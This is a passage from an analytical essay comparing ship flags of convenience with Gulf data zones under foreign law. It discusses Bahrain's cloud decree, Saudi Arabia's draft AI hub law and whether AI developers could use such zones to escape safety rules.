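# Flags of convenience in shipping as a precedent for jurisdiction-shopping AI compute

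## How a ship comes under a foreign state's law

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state with which a ship's owner has little other connection, chosen because taxes there are low, crews are cheap or the rules are light. The choice matters legally because the flag state's law applies on board when the ship is on the open sea. A tanker owned by a Greek family, managed from Monaco and crewed by Filipino sailors may therefore be under Liberian law. Shipowners have worked this way for about a century. Two Gulf states have recently taken what looks like a similar step for computing. Bahrain has enacted a law that lets a foreign state's law govern computing in a local data centre, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one. Whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could use such places as shipowners use Liberia depends a good deal on how the maritime arrangement works.

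### Flag state, coastal state and port state

No state owns the high seas, so no state's territorial law applies there. International law instead gives each ship a nationality. The owner enters the ship in a state's register, and the state issues papers and lets the ship fly its flag. That state, called the flag state, then has authority over the ship, its master and its crew. Lawyers once explained this authority by treating the ship as a floating piece of the flag state's territory. Most have abandoned that view, and the more usual one is that a ship is property, which the law places under one state's authority so that some government is answerable for it.

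The rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which came into force in 1994. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. The treaty does not define the link or set a penalty for its absence, and lawyers still dispute what it means.

Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under one flag only and, apart from exceptions expressly provided for in treaties, is subject to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. A ship may not change flags during a voyage or in a port of call unless its ownership or registry really changes. If a ship switches between two flags for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality. The article stops a master from swapping flags at will but does little to stop an owner from moving the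 ship to another register.

Article 94 sets out the duties that go with this authority. The flag state must effectively exercise "jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over its ships. It must keep a register, have qualified surveyors examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, see that the officers are competent, regulate labour conditions on board, and hold an inquiry after serious accidents on the high seas. These measures must conform to generally accepted international standards. The strongest remedy Article 94 gives a state that suspects neglect is to report the facts to the flag state, which must look into the matter and act "if appropriate".

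The flag state's exclusive jurisdiction has exceptions. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy or slave trading, or of having no nationality. A less familiar exception covers pirate radio, meaning unauthorised broadcasts to the public from a ship on the high seas. Both the flag state and any state where the public can receive the broadcasts may prosecute the people responsible. The drafters evidently saw that a ship selling a service to people on shore raised different problems from a ship carrying cargo.

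Closer to land, the flag state shares authority with the coastal state. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state is sovereign but must allow foreign ships innocent passage. It may make laws on navigation, pollution and customs, but it may set standards for a passing ship's design, construction, crewing or equipment only to put generally accepted international rules into effect. Further out, to 200 nautical miles, its powers over a passing ship mostly concern pollution and natural resources, and it may detain the ship only with clear evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage.

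A state has full sovereignty over its ports because they lie in its internal waters, so it can refuse entry to a foreign merchant ship or set conditions for it. It can also inspect the ship and detain it if it is unsafe, which is known as port-state control. UNCLOS also allows a port state to prosecute a ship in its port for an illegal discharge on the high seas. Merchant ships have to call at ports to do business, so they regularly leave the high seas, where the flag state's authority is most exclusive, and come under the port state's jurisdiction.

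### From Panama to Liberia and the Marshall Islands

American owners were the first to make regular commercial use of a foreign flag. In the 1920s, US-owned ships registered in Panama kept serving alcohol to passengers during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI. Before the United States entered the Second World War, owners also used the Panamanian flag to carry supplies to the European allies, because the Neutrality Act kept US-flagged ships out of the war zone. Unlike the passenger lines, which were escaping a law their government meant to enforce, the wartime ships served a cause that Washington largely favoured but could not openly join.

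Americans also helped create Liberia's register. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, set up a company to develop the Liberian economy, and people connected with the company drafted the maritime code that Liberia enacted in 1948. A private business ran the register from New York and shared the fees with the government in Monrovia. This arrangement has continued through several changes of contractor and a civil war. The current operator, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), is a US-based company overseen by the Liberia Maritime Authority (allAfrica, *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry*, 2026).

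LISCR took over the Liberian register in 2000 from another American firm, International Registries, Inc., which had fallen out with the Liberian government. By then, International Registries had spent about ten years using its expertise to build up a register for the Marshall Islands, which it still administers (company notice, *Marshall Islands Registry Opens First Irish Office*, The Maritime Executive). A state can apparently build a large register with very little shipping of its own and without much of a shipping ministry, provided it can hire a competent contractor.

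The US government tolerated this partly because it still expected to call on the ships in wartime. During the Cold War, its military planners counted American-owned ships under the Panamanian and Liberian flags as being under "effective US control". Owners elsewhere followed the Americans to cut costs after the oil price rises of 1973, when trade fell but subsidised yards went on building ships, leaving owners with too many. Other governments, attracted by the fees, opened registers of their own, including Bolivia and Mongolia, which have no coast.

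Some of the old maritime states responded by offering similar terms. Norway in 1987 and Denmark in 1988 set up second, "international" registers alongside their ordinary ones, with looser rules on hiring foreign crew. These have kept some ships under their national flags, but not very many. At the start of 2025 the Danish international register held 1.0% of world shipping capacity and the Norwegian one 0.8%, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the UN's trade and development body.

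### Who holds the tonnage now

In the same survey, ships flying the flag of a country other than their owner's made up 70% of the world's carrying capacity. The share was 88% for Greek owners, 84% for Japanese and 61% for Chinese, but only 12% for Indonesian owners and 7% for Saudi ones. The world figure is closer to half when measured by number of ships, probably because small vessels in local trades have less reason to leave their home register.

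A foreign flag need not belong to an open registry, which accepts foreign-owned ships as a matter of policy. In *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, the German shipping institute ISL put the ten largest open registries at 1.30 billion deadweight tons, or 55% of the world's merchant tonnage. Deadweight measures the weight a ship can carry; gross tonnage, the other common unit, reflects its size.

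The registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have far more capacity than the other open registries. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives their capacity on 1 January 2026, and *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports UNCTAD's world total for the same date as 2.53 billion deadweight tons. The 2026 shares below are each registry's capacity divided by that total. The last column uses industry figures that allAfrica published in September.

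| Flag | Deadweight, Jan 2025 (share) | Deadweight, Jan 2026 (share) | Gross tonnage, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 424m (17.4%) | 447m (17.7%) | 317.4m |
| Panama | 371m (15.2%) | 350m (13.8%) | 196.0m |
| Marshall Islands | 305m (12.5%) | 318m (12.6%) | 212.7m |

The three flags together cover about 44% of the world's shipping capacity. Liberia, which now has the largest register, also had the largest for much of the 1970s and 1980s, before Panama led for three decades.

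Panama's registered gross tonnage fell by 15% in the first eight months of 2026, and the Marshall Islands passed it for second place. This was partly because Panama stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old in 2025. But allAfrica also reports pressure from China. After Panama removed operators linked to the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison from two ports on the canal, Chinese authorities began to scrutinize Panamanian-flagged ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies would finance new vessels only if the owner left the flag. China has no say over who may register in Panama, but shipowners need its ports and money, and that seems to have been enough to make many of them change flags within a year.

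### What the owner buys and what the register earns

Tax is the best-known attraction. An open registry typically charges an entry fee and then an annual sum based on the ship's tonnage, and does not tax the ship's profits. This advantage has shrunk because many traditional maritime states now offer shipowners a tonnage-based tax too. Crew costs have probably lasted better as a reason to leave a national registry. If a state reserves jobs on its ships for its own citizens, the owner has to pay that state's wages, whereas an open registry lets the owner hire from anywhere.

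Flags of convenience vary more in how lightly they regulate ships than the term implies. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all parties to the main international conventions on safety, pollution and seafarers' labour, so on paper their ships must meet much the same technical standards as Danish or Japanese ones. But registers differ in how strictly they check ships and how much they want to know about their customers. RUSI finds that open registries often do not verify a ship's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls it and takes the profit.

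Much of the secrecy comes from company law and not from the flag itself. Suppose a family in Athens wants to buy a bulk carrier:

1. The family's lawyers form a new company in Liberia or the Marshall Islands. It has no staff and no premises there beyond a registered agent's address, and its shares belong to a holding company, perhaps in a further jurisdiction.
2. The new company buys the ship, usually with a bank loan. The ship is its only asset.
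3. The company applies to the register, often through an office in Piraeus, London or Hong Kong. It shows proof of title, evidence that any previous register has released the ship, insurance papers, and safety certificates from a classification society, a private body that surveys ships.
4. The register enters the ship and records the bank's mortgage. A management company in Athens then hires the crew and runs the vessel under contract.

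If the family owns twenty ships, it repeats this for each one, so each ship has its own company. Someone with a claim against one ship can generally reach that ship and its insurance, but the company owns nothing else, and the other nineteen companies are not legally liable for the debt. Someone who wants to know who is behind the ship finds a company's name and an agent's address.

Forming a local company can also satisfy a nationality rule. Liberian law in principle requires a Liberian owner, but it counts a company formed in Liberia as Liberian. This is an incorporation test, which depends on where a company is registered, not on what it does there. Panama registers ships for owners of any nationality. The Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR) registers both companies and ships, so an owner can get the company and the flag from the same organization.

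The state earns modest sums from its register. Researcher George Tengbeh, cited by allAfrica, estimated Liberia's maritime revenue at about $30 million in 2026. Across the fleet that allAfrica reports, that is less than ten cents per gross ton, or a little under $5,000 for each of 6,167 ships. The estimate presumably excludes what the register's operator keeps. Even so, the price of a flag is tiny compared with the value of the ship, and a register that earns so little from each ship has to attract many of them.

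### Open registry or flag of convenience?

UNCTAD uses "open register" as a neutral term for a register that accepts foreign-owned ships, has minimal nationality requirements and offers shipowners some benefits. Critics use "flag of convenience" for an open register that owners choose for low taxes, cheap labour or light rules, and two attempts to define that term have been influential.

The first came from a British committee of inquiry into shipping under Lord Rochdale, which reported in 1970. It listed six features that flags of convenience had in common:

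- Non-citizens may own or control the ships.
- Registration is easy, often through a consul abroad, and the owner may leave at will.
- The state levies little or no local tax on the ships' income, beyond an entry fee and an annual fee by tonnage.
- The state is a small power that has no foreseeable need of so many ships itself, but for which small charges on a large tonnage bring in significant income.
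- Foreigners may freely crew the ships.
- The state has neither the power nor the administrative machinery to impose national or international rules effectively, and neither the wish nor the power to control the shipping companies.

The first five items concern policy and circumstance, and a reader can mostly look them up. The sixth is a judgement about capacity and will, and most of the argument since has been about it. The larger open registries would accept much of the list as a fair description of their business but would reject the sixth item outright.

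The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents transport unions, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, the year of Liberia's maritime code. It defines a ship as sailing under a flag of convenience when its beneficial ownership and control lie in a country other than that of the flag. Taken literally, this definition would cover most of the world's tonnage, including well-run ships. In practice, an ITF committee assesses each register and also considers the state's record on labour rights, safety and the environment. Its list has included Malta and Cyprus, both members of the European Union, and Germany's second register, but not Singapore, which has a large fleet and many foreign-controlled ships. A union federation has good reason to focus on jobs and wages, but that focus makes the list a poor guide to which flags neglect safety.

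A shipowner can bring a ship under a foreign state's law by forming a company, filing some papers and paying a fee. Other states generally respect the result because a ship spends much of its working life in waters where no state's territorial law applies. A data centre always stands on some state's territory, so foreign law can govern inside it only if that state agrees not to apply its own, as the Bahraini law and the Saudi draft provide. It remains unclear whether law could attach to computing as it does to ships, through a formal act in a state of the developer's choosing, and whether the states where AI developers have their staff and customers would accept this.

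## What data zones under foreign law offer, and the case for them

Governments first put computers abroad under their own law to protect their own records. In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks shut down Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia had moved much of its administration online, and after years of such attacks it decided to keep copies of its most important data outside the country. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg on hosting data and information systems. The bill to approve the agreement, *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), went to Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, that September.

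The arrangement, usually called a data embassy, works like a lease with diplomatic protection. Under the text reproduced by ComplexDiscovery (2022), Luxembourg supplies premises in working order, Estonia pays rent, and Luxembourg must let Estonia's authorised representative in. The premises are inviolable, so no Luxembourg judge, official or police officer may enter them or look at the data unless Estonia agrees (Euronews, 2019). According to the OECD's observatory for public-sector innovation (OPSI), the Luxembourg government owns the data centre and Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for security. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up "data embassy" in Luxembourg* reported a plan to store ten databases there, including the treasury's information system, the pension and business registers and the database of identity documents.

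Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews that the room was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The claim to territory goes too far, since even an ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory and the host has only promised to stay out. It echoes the old idea that a ship is a floating piece of its flag state. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that arrangements like this one fall outside the Vienna Convention, the treaty on diplomatic missions, so the two governments had to write the protections themselves. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

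In the Estonian case, a single government supplies the law, owns the data and uses the computers. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have widened the idea to cover private companies and general computing. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, calls them "sovereignty-sellers" because they are less concerned with protecting their own data than with attracting other people's. They offer data zones, which are data centres or parts of data centres where a foreign state's law governs the content or the operations. The host state is the one where the data zone is located, and the guest state is the one whose law applies.

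### Bahrain's decree of 2018

The stated purpose of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* is to encourage foreigners to use and invest in cloud computing in the country. Bahrain's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission publishes an English translation, which is barely three pages long.

The decree protects "customers", who must be foreign parties that have signed a cloud-computing contract. A foreign party is any public or private entity that validly exists under the law of a foreign state on Bahrain's approved list. The entity need not have staff, premises or business in that state, so a newly formed company with none of these would qualify.

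The foreign law governs "customer content", which covers the software, data, text, audio, video and images that the customer or its users send to the provider, as well as any "computational results" they derive from the service. An AI developer's code and training data are plainly customer content once uploaded. Computational results seem to include the model's weights, which are the numbers that a training run produces and that make up the finished model, and the answers the model later gives to its users. The wording seems wide enough to cover AI, although the drafters, writing in 2018, were probably thinking of ordinary business computing.

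Customer content is subject to the laws of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established", and to the "exclusive jurisdiction" of that state's courts and public authorities. More than one state may fit that description, because many legal systems treat a company as domiciled where its central management is, even if it was formed elsewhere. The decree does not specify which state takes priority.

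According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), Swiss law can apply to data that a Swiss company hosts in Bahrain. A Swiss court may order the company or its Bahraini provider to disclose the data, preserve it or give access to it. The provider must tell Bahrain's Attorney General about the order as soon as practicable and hand over a copy. Once the order is final and beyond appeal, the Swiss court can ask the Attorney General or the competent Bahraini judge to enforce it, and they must do so within their powers under Bahrain's law on information technology crimes. A Liberian court has no such local help when a Liberian-flagged ship is on the high seas, where there are no local police.

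The decree concerns only content, which is narrower than talk of "sovereignty" implies. The building, the provider, the staff and the power supply stay under Bahraini law. A rule about what a developer must do before training a large model, such as notifying a regulator, is not obviously a rule about content. The provider must also offer its service "to the public", so a developer that built a data centre in Bahrain only for its own use would seem to get nothing from the decree.

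Bahrain's Council of Ministers decides which states and data centres are on the list. It can remove either by regulation, but the decree continues to apply to them for another 120 calendar days. Customers can use that time to move their content, which is generous for a database but could be tight for a developer in the middle of a long training run.

The decree does not require the foreign state to agree, and it gives that state no duties. A flag state has duties towards its ships, at least on paper, but Bahrain can list a state that has not undertaken to supervise anyone. Exclusive jurisdiction is also weaker under the decree than at sea, because a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction comes from a treaty that other states have accepted, whereas the decree can bind only Bahrain. A court in a third country can still order a company within its jurisdiction to produce files that the company keeps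 in Manama.

### The three Saudi hubs

Saudi Arabia's proposal is more elaborate. Its telecoms and technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 (CST, 2025). The consultation closed a month later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025). In *KSA*, O'Connell (2025), a technology lawyer in the region, writes that the draft mentions artificial intelligence only in its title. The text uses the term "advanced technologies" instead.

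A hub is either a whole data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked section of one. The draft proposes three kinds.

A private hub is for a foreign government's sole use, and is the type of hub closest to Estonia's room in Luxembourg. The guest state must first sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The guest state's law then applies inside the hub, and it is fully responsible for running it. Its staff, premises, communications and data have diplomatic-style immunities, and Saudi officials may enter only in an emergency such as a fire. Saudi Arabia promises protection and the necessary resources in return for the guest state's compliance with international law.

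An extended hub involves a company, which the draft calls the operator. It requires one agreement with the guest state and another with the operator, subject to approval by a Saudi authority that the government has yet to name, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The guest state's law governs the operator's services. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* adds that the guest government must guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international best practice on data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services. This guarantee is the closest equivalent in either Gulf instrument to the duties of a flag state, and a government would presumably hesitate to give one for a company it barely knew. Outside the hub, the operator remains under Saudi law unless it obtains an exemption.

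A virtual hub needs no treaty. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs it, and the Saudi authority approves both the provider and the foreign states whose law may apply. As in Bahrain, the foreign law applies to customer content, and Saudi officials help enforce final orders from the foreign state's courts. The provider can use an approved state's law only for customers domiciled or incorporated in that state.

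Extended hubs may have no rule that the operator or its subscribers must come from the guest state. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the operator as hosting for itself or its own subscribers, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes operators as "serving themselves or others". Neither mentions such a rule, nor does Al Tamimi's article-by-article summary. Summaries leave things out, so this is only suggestive, but the regulator's own announcement supports it, saying that extended and virtual hubs are for large AI and cloud companies to host their customers from around the world. O'Connell reads the draft more narrowly, with the extended hub hosting data *for* the guest state and the operator only managing it. On that reading, a private developer from elsewhere would have little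 use for an extended hub. The broader reading fits the announcement better, though it would be odd for a virtual hub to require a formal tie to the foreign state but no treaty with it, while an extended hub required a treaty and perhaps no tie.

Saudi Arabia keeps considerable power in all three cases. In a virtual hub, its authorities may act if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing some content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or could amount to interference in another state's internal affairs. The reference to other states would allow Saudi Arabia to step in if a foreign government complained about what a model in a Saudi data centre was doing, although nothing obliges it to. The Council of Ministers may also end any agreement or approval if diplomatic relations with the guest state lapse, or to protect the kingdom's safety, national security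 or sovereignty. Customers of a virtual hub would then have at least 120 days to leave. For the other hubs, Al Tamimi says, the bilateral agreement sets the period.

O'Connell adds that the Saudi authority would keep a register of all hubs, the foreign states connected with them and the agreements behind them. Unlike a ship register, this one would be kept by the state giving up jurisdiction, which has good reason to know where its own law no longer applies.

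### Whether the Saudi law is in force

In August 2026 Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, MCIT, described all three hubs as "formalized through the new Global AI Hub Law", as if the law had passed, in its investor brochure *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). But the law firm CMS says in an undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, that the draft has not become law, and Nighat was still calling it a draft on 27 August. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a July review of the year's new Saudi policies on AI and data, does not include the Hub Law in its main findings. No royal decree or cabinet approval had come to light by December 2026. The ministry may know of a text that the government has yet to publish, but more likely it is advertising the hubs before the law has passed.

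The brochure is still useful evidence of what the kingdom wants to sell. It promises both governments and private operators "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity" in extended hubs, under agreements between governments. The draft law was much less definite, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) found its wording on privileges for extended hubs unclear. If the final law matched the brochure, a private company's computing could receive a protection that no merchant ship has, since immunity at sea belongs only to warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

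Foreign law is also only one part of a larger package. The same brochure offers land near power lines, electricity tariffs fixed for 15 years, duty-free imports of AI processors, and state-backed finance. A shipowner who registers in Liberia buys almost nothing there except Liberian law, and gets the ship, crew and fuel elsewhere. An AI company might well choose a Saudi hub for the electricity and treat the legal terms as a bonus, so attracting many customers would not prove that any of them came to avoid rules.

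### The case the promoters make

Supporters of data zones argue that modern AI needs more electricity, land and specialised hardware than most countries can readily provide. In a joint paper, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain & Company say that a training facility needs at least 200 acres and that the largest AI data centres may draw five million gallons of water a day. The Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that most countries cannot pay for enough computing to meet their own demand, least of all for training the most advanced models. Their governments can build slowly at home, or they can rent computing abroad and accept that another state's courts and police may gain access to their data. A data zone would let a government rent abroad while keeping its data under its own law.

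G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sells this as a product with two parts. "Digital Embassies" are agreements between governments that settle in advance whose law applies. "Greenshield" is the technical layer, which controls who can log in, how the system handles data and what it records for auditors. The company says that together they treat sovereignty "like a flag that travels with a workload". G42 compares this to a diplomatic mission and seems not to have had merchant shipping in mind, but the image suits shipping too, because a workload could move between G42's computing clusters in North America, Europe and the Emirates under the same law. However, it could move only among places whose governments had agreed, whereas a ship can carry its flag onto the high seas without anyone's permission.

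The World Economic Forum makes the broadest case. It says digital embassies keep services running when a country's own systems fail, supply capacity faster than the country can build it, and spare governments large investments that later sit idle. Its last argument is the most relevant to regulation. Many states now require certain data to stay within their borders because they fear losing control of it elsewhere. The Forum argues that they could drop this requirement and still control the data if their own law applied to it abroad.

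The Forum says a data zone can be set up by treaty, as Estonia did, or by the host's own statute, as Bahrain did. A treaty gives firm protection but takes a long time to negotiate, while a statute is faster. In either case, the Forum wants a clear agreement on who may see the data, a log of every access request from the host state, independent audits, and a tested plan for moving out. It also wants customers to be free to encrypt their data without giving an intermediary the keys. This is sensible advice for a ministry about to move its tax records. The Forum also warns that weak or incomplete laws can leave loopholes that others exploit, damaging national reputations, but it does not say who might exploit them or how.

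The Tony Blair Institute is more careful about how far the Estonian precedent stretches. It ranks arrangements in four tiers:

1. A state keeps backups abroad so that it can recover its data.
2. It can restart essential systems from abroad if those at home fail.
3. It can go on serving citizens from abroad even when its normal administration has broken down.
4. It uses foreign computing for AI that it could not run at home on the necessary scale.

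The Institute considers only the first well tried. Legal promises from the host are not enough at the fourth, because a private supplier may withdraw its service or another government may impose an embargo. The Institute also doubts that demand is large enough to justify building for it, and admits that nobody knows how well the legal guarantees would hold in a crisis. A host could apply pressure more quietly, by delaying permits or raising costs during a trade dispute. The Institute still favours going ahead in small steps, starting with trusted allies. It says that pooling the needs of several governments may be one of the few ways for a host with a small home market to attract a large cloud company.

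Some lawyers see the same benefit for companies. Nils Rauer, a specialist in AI law at Pinsent Masons, suggests that a Saudi hub could let the EU's data-protection rules and its AI Act apply there without a complex procedure. A European hospital could then use Saudi electricity and still answer to European regulators. On this view, a data zone would be close to the opposite of a flag of convenience, because it would extend the reach of a strict legal order.

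That description is fair when the customer really comes from the state whose law applies. A government always does, and a company does if it is incorporated in the state where it has its managers, staff and owners. But the Bahraini decree and the Saudi virtual hub also accept incorporation alone, so a developer may be able to pick the law that follows its data by choosing where to incorporate. None of the promoters argues for this use, and their case does not depend on it, but the instruments do not rule it out.

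### Sovereignty washing

Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, accuses the promoters of "sovereignty washing", in which a state gets formal legal control while others control the machines. Even the Estonian project relied on Microsoft to make it technically workable, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. She borrows the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" from the researchers Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, who use it to describe technology companies repackaging independence as a service customers can buy from them.

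The criticism seems too hard on Estonia. Buying equipment from Dell does not put Dell in charge of it, and Estonia controls the encryption and decides who has access. An encrypted backup can sit in Luxembourg for years without anyone there being able to read it. AI computing is harder to protect because a processor normally has to work on readable data. Special hardware can shield the data during processing, but the customer then has to trust whoever makes the hardware and updates its software. Nighat's argument is therefore stronger when the arrangement moves from storing records towards training and running models. The Gulf hosts are moving in that direction, but they do not fully control the machines either, since Washington has a say over the American chips inside them.

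She also raises the problem of physical security. In March 2026 drones struck Amazon data centres in the region, and airports and a stock market stopped working. An inviolability clause keeps out the police but doesn't protect a data centre from drones. Estonia chose Luxembourg because it was safer than home, but a customer in Oslo or Singapore could hardly have considered the Gulf safer than home that spring. The attacks have increased interest in data embassies in general, since they show why a government should keep copies of its data abroad, but they weaken these particular hosts' claim to be neutral ground.

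Nighat also doubts that poorer countries can copy the Estonian model quickly. Estonia had spent decades building digital administration, and both it and Luxembourg had EU law behind their agreement. Two states without a shared legal order would depend much more on goodwill. These problems matter to guest states that want more control and may not get it. But a developer looking for a lenient regime may be content with a guest state that has legal authority on paper and no practical means of seeing what happens in the data centre.

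### Which state plays the flag state?

In a data zone, the guest state supplies the law, as a flag state does for a ship. The host state provides the land and agrees not to exercise part of its own jurisdiction. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia are hosts, so although they advertise like open registries, their legal role differs from that of Panama and Liberia.

| In shipping | In a data zone | What it contributes | Where the likeness is weak |
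|---|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Guest state | The law that applies | Bahrain can list a state that has accepted no duties |
| Coastal state | Host state | Territory, power, local enforcement | The host gives up jurisdiction by its own choice and can take it back |
| Ship | Customer content, or the hub itself in private and extended hubs | The thing the law attaches to | Content can be copied, and the data centre cannot sail away |
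| Shipowning company | Subsidiary formed in the guest state | The formal tie to that state | An extended hub may not require one |
| Owner's country | Developer's home state | Managers, staff, capital | Engineers and researchers matter more than a shipowner's office staff |
| Port state | State where the developer sells | Access to customers | The service arrives by cable, so there is nothing to detain at a quay |

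Data zones also differ from open registries in who gets paid. Liberia collects fees from shipowners, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, but in a data zone the host state and its companies collect the rent. The guest state, whose law applies, may earn nothing, and under an extended hub it also has to vouch for an operator. A large state such as Germany or India has no obvious motive to let outside operators use its law in another country. A small state that gets part of its income from registering companies would have one, because each new subsidiary pays a fee. The closest equivalent to an open registry would therefore require two governments, one selling incorporation and the other selling computing.

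### One developer and four states

Suppose a developer has its managers, engineers and main shareholders in country A. Country A requires outside testing of powerful models before release, but country B does not. The developer forms a subsidiary in B, with a registered agent and no employees. The subsidiary rents computing power from a cloud provider in C, trains a model there and sells access to it in D. The developer is a third-country developer, meaning that its home state is neither the host nor the guest.

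If C's law is the same as Bahrain's, and C's cabinet has listed both B and the data centre, the subsidiary is a foreign party as soon as it validly exists under B's law. Its code, its data and probably the trained weights are customer content. C will recognise the authority of B's courts over that content and help enforce B's final orders. If the parent company in A had signed the contract itself, A's law would have applied, provided that A was listed. Registering the subsidiary in B therefore changes the governing law, much as a shipowner can satisfy Liberia's nationality rule by forming a company in Monrovia.

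A could reply that the subsidiary is really domiciled in A, where its managers make all the decisions, and that the decree therefore points to A. The decree's wording leaves room for that argument. Whether incorporation should be a sufficient tie at all is a version of the old dispute about the "genuine link".

C now treats the content as governed by B's law, but B's rules on AI may not apply to the training run. Legislatures usually write such rules for companies that operate or sell in their own country, and the subsidiary does neither in B. C has therefore withdrawn its law from the content, and B may have no law that applies to it. This gap could arise unintentionally, since B might have strict AI rules at home and never have considered a data centre in the Gulf. Under a Saudi extended hub the gap would probably be smaller, because B's government would have signed an agreement and guaranteed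 the operator's conduct. If subscribers need no tie to the guest state, the developer might not even need the subsidiary, because it could rent computing from an operator that already works under B's law.

Nothing in B or C stops A from giving orders to its own residents. A can forbid the parent company to train an untested model anywhere, directly or through a subsidiary, and fine its directors if it does. But A loses C's help. If A wants the weights or the records of the training run, it cannot use the decree to make C's Attorney General obtain them, because on C's reading that right belongs to B.

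D has no authority over the data centre or the subsidiary's paperwork, but it controls the conditions of sale on its own territory. It can demand the same tests as A before its citizens may use the model. The developer would then have to test the model anyway or give up D's customers. If D is as relaxed as B, the only government in the chain that wants the tests is A, where the developer's staff still are.

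## The case that AI developers will shop for lax law

A large ship is hard to hide, yet its owner can put it under the law of a country it may never visit. Software is likely to be even harder to hold to one country's rules, as Brian Nussbaum argued in his essay *Offshore* (2023). Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst who teaches at the University at Albany, wrote it about half a year after ChatGPT's release, when few governments had rules for AI.

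Most of the essay is about offshore finance, with ships as a second example. A trust in Liechtenstein can own a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht registered in Panama and a flat in Miami. No single tax authority can easily reach the person at the end of the chain. Nussbaum imagines a similar chain for AI. A firm wants to sell disinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, though its own country's law may forbid the sale. It sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses a model from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum expects lawyers and consultants to find such arrangements for clients. He also expects American states to compete for the business, as Delaware does for companies and South Dakota for trusts.

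The comparison with ships supports this case less well than it seems to. Shipowners who use a foreign flag don't normally need to hide the ship. Liberian law applies aboard a Liberian tanker even if everyone knows where it is, because other states accept that it does. Being hard to track helps people break the law in secret, but it does little for a developer who wants to choose a law openly. That developer needs one state to supply a lenient law and other states to respect it. Bahrain's decree provides something like the lenient law but cannot make other states respect it.

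A stronger argument, which does not depend on the shipping precedent, is that a safety rule for AI could fail even if nearly every developer obeyed it. A badly kept tanker mostly endangers its crew and the coasts it passes, but a dangerous model could do harm far from where it was trained. One lenient state with enough chips and electricity might therefore be enough to defeat the rule. The developers most likely to go there would also be the ones the rule was meant for, since a careful company loses less by complying.

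Nussbaum conceded that the best systems then belonged to large firms with much to lose, and based the forecast on models becoming smaller and cheaper. Models have since become both, but this also gives their owners less reason to go offshore. A disinformation firm can download a capable model and run it on a few machines at home, without a holding company in Bermuda. Jurisdiction-shopping for computing matters mostly to developers who need a very large data centre for training, and most of them are the large firms that Nussbaum thought had reason to be careful.

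United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, says that developers "might" move to escape safety audits, but names none that has. It opens with a comparison to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. It also notes that multinationals, unlike many start-ups, can afford lawyers to work through dozens of legal regimes.

### Regulatory flight in the papers of 2024

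Two papers on compute governance gave the concern a more technical form in early 2024. Compute governance is the idea that governments can supervise AI by supervising the chips and data centres it runs on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used the term "regulatory flight" for moving activities to less heavily regulated jurisdictions. They suggested that some customers might prefer the cloud provider that could see the least of their activity. They did not estimate how common this would be, and listed it as a question for research.

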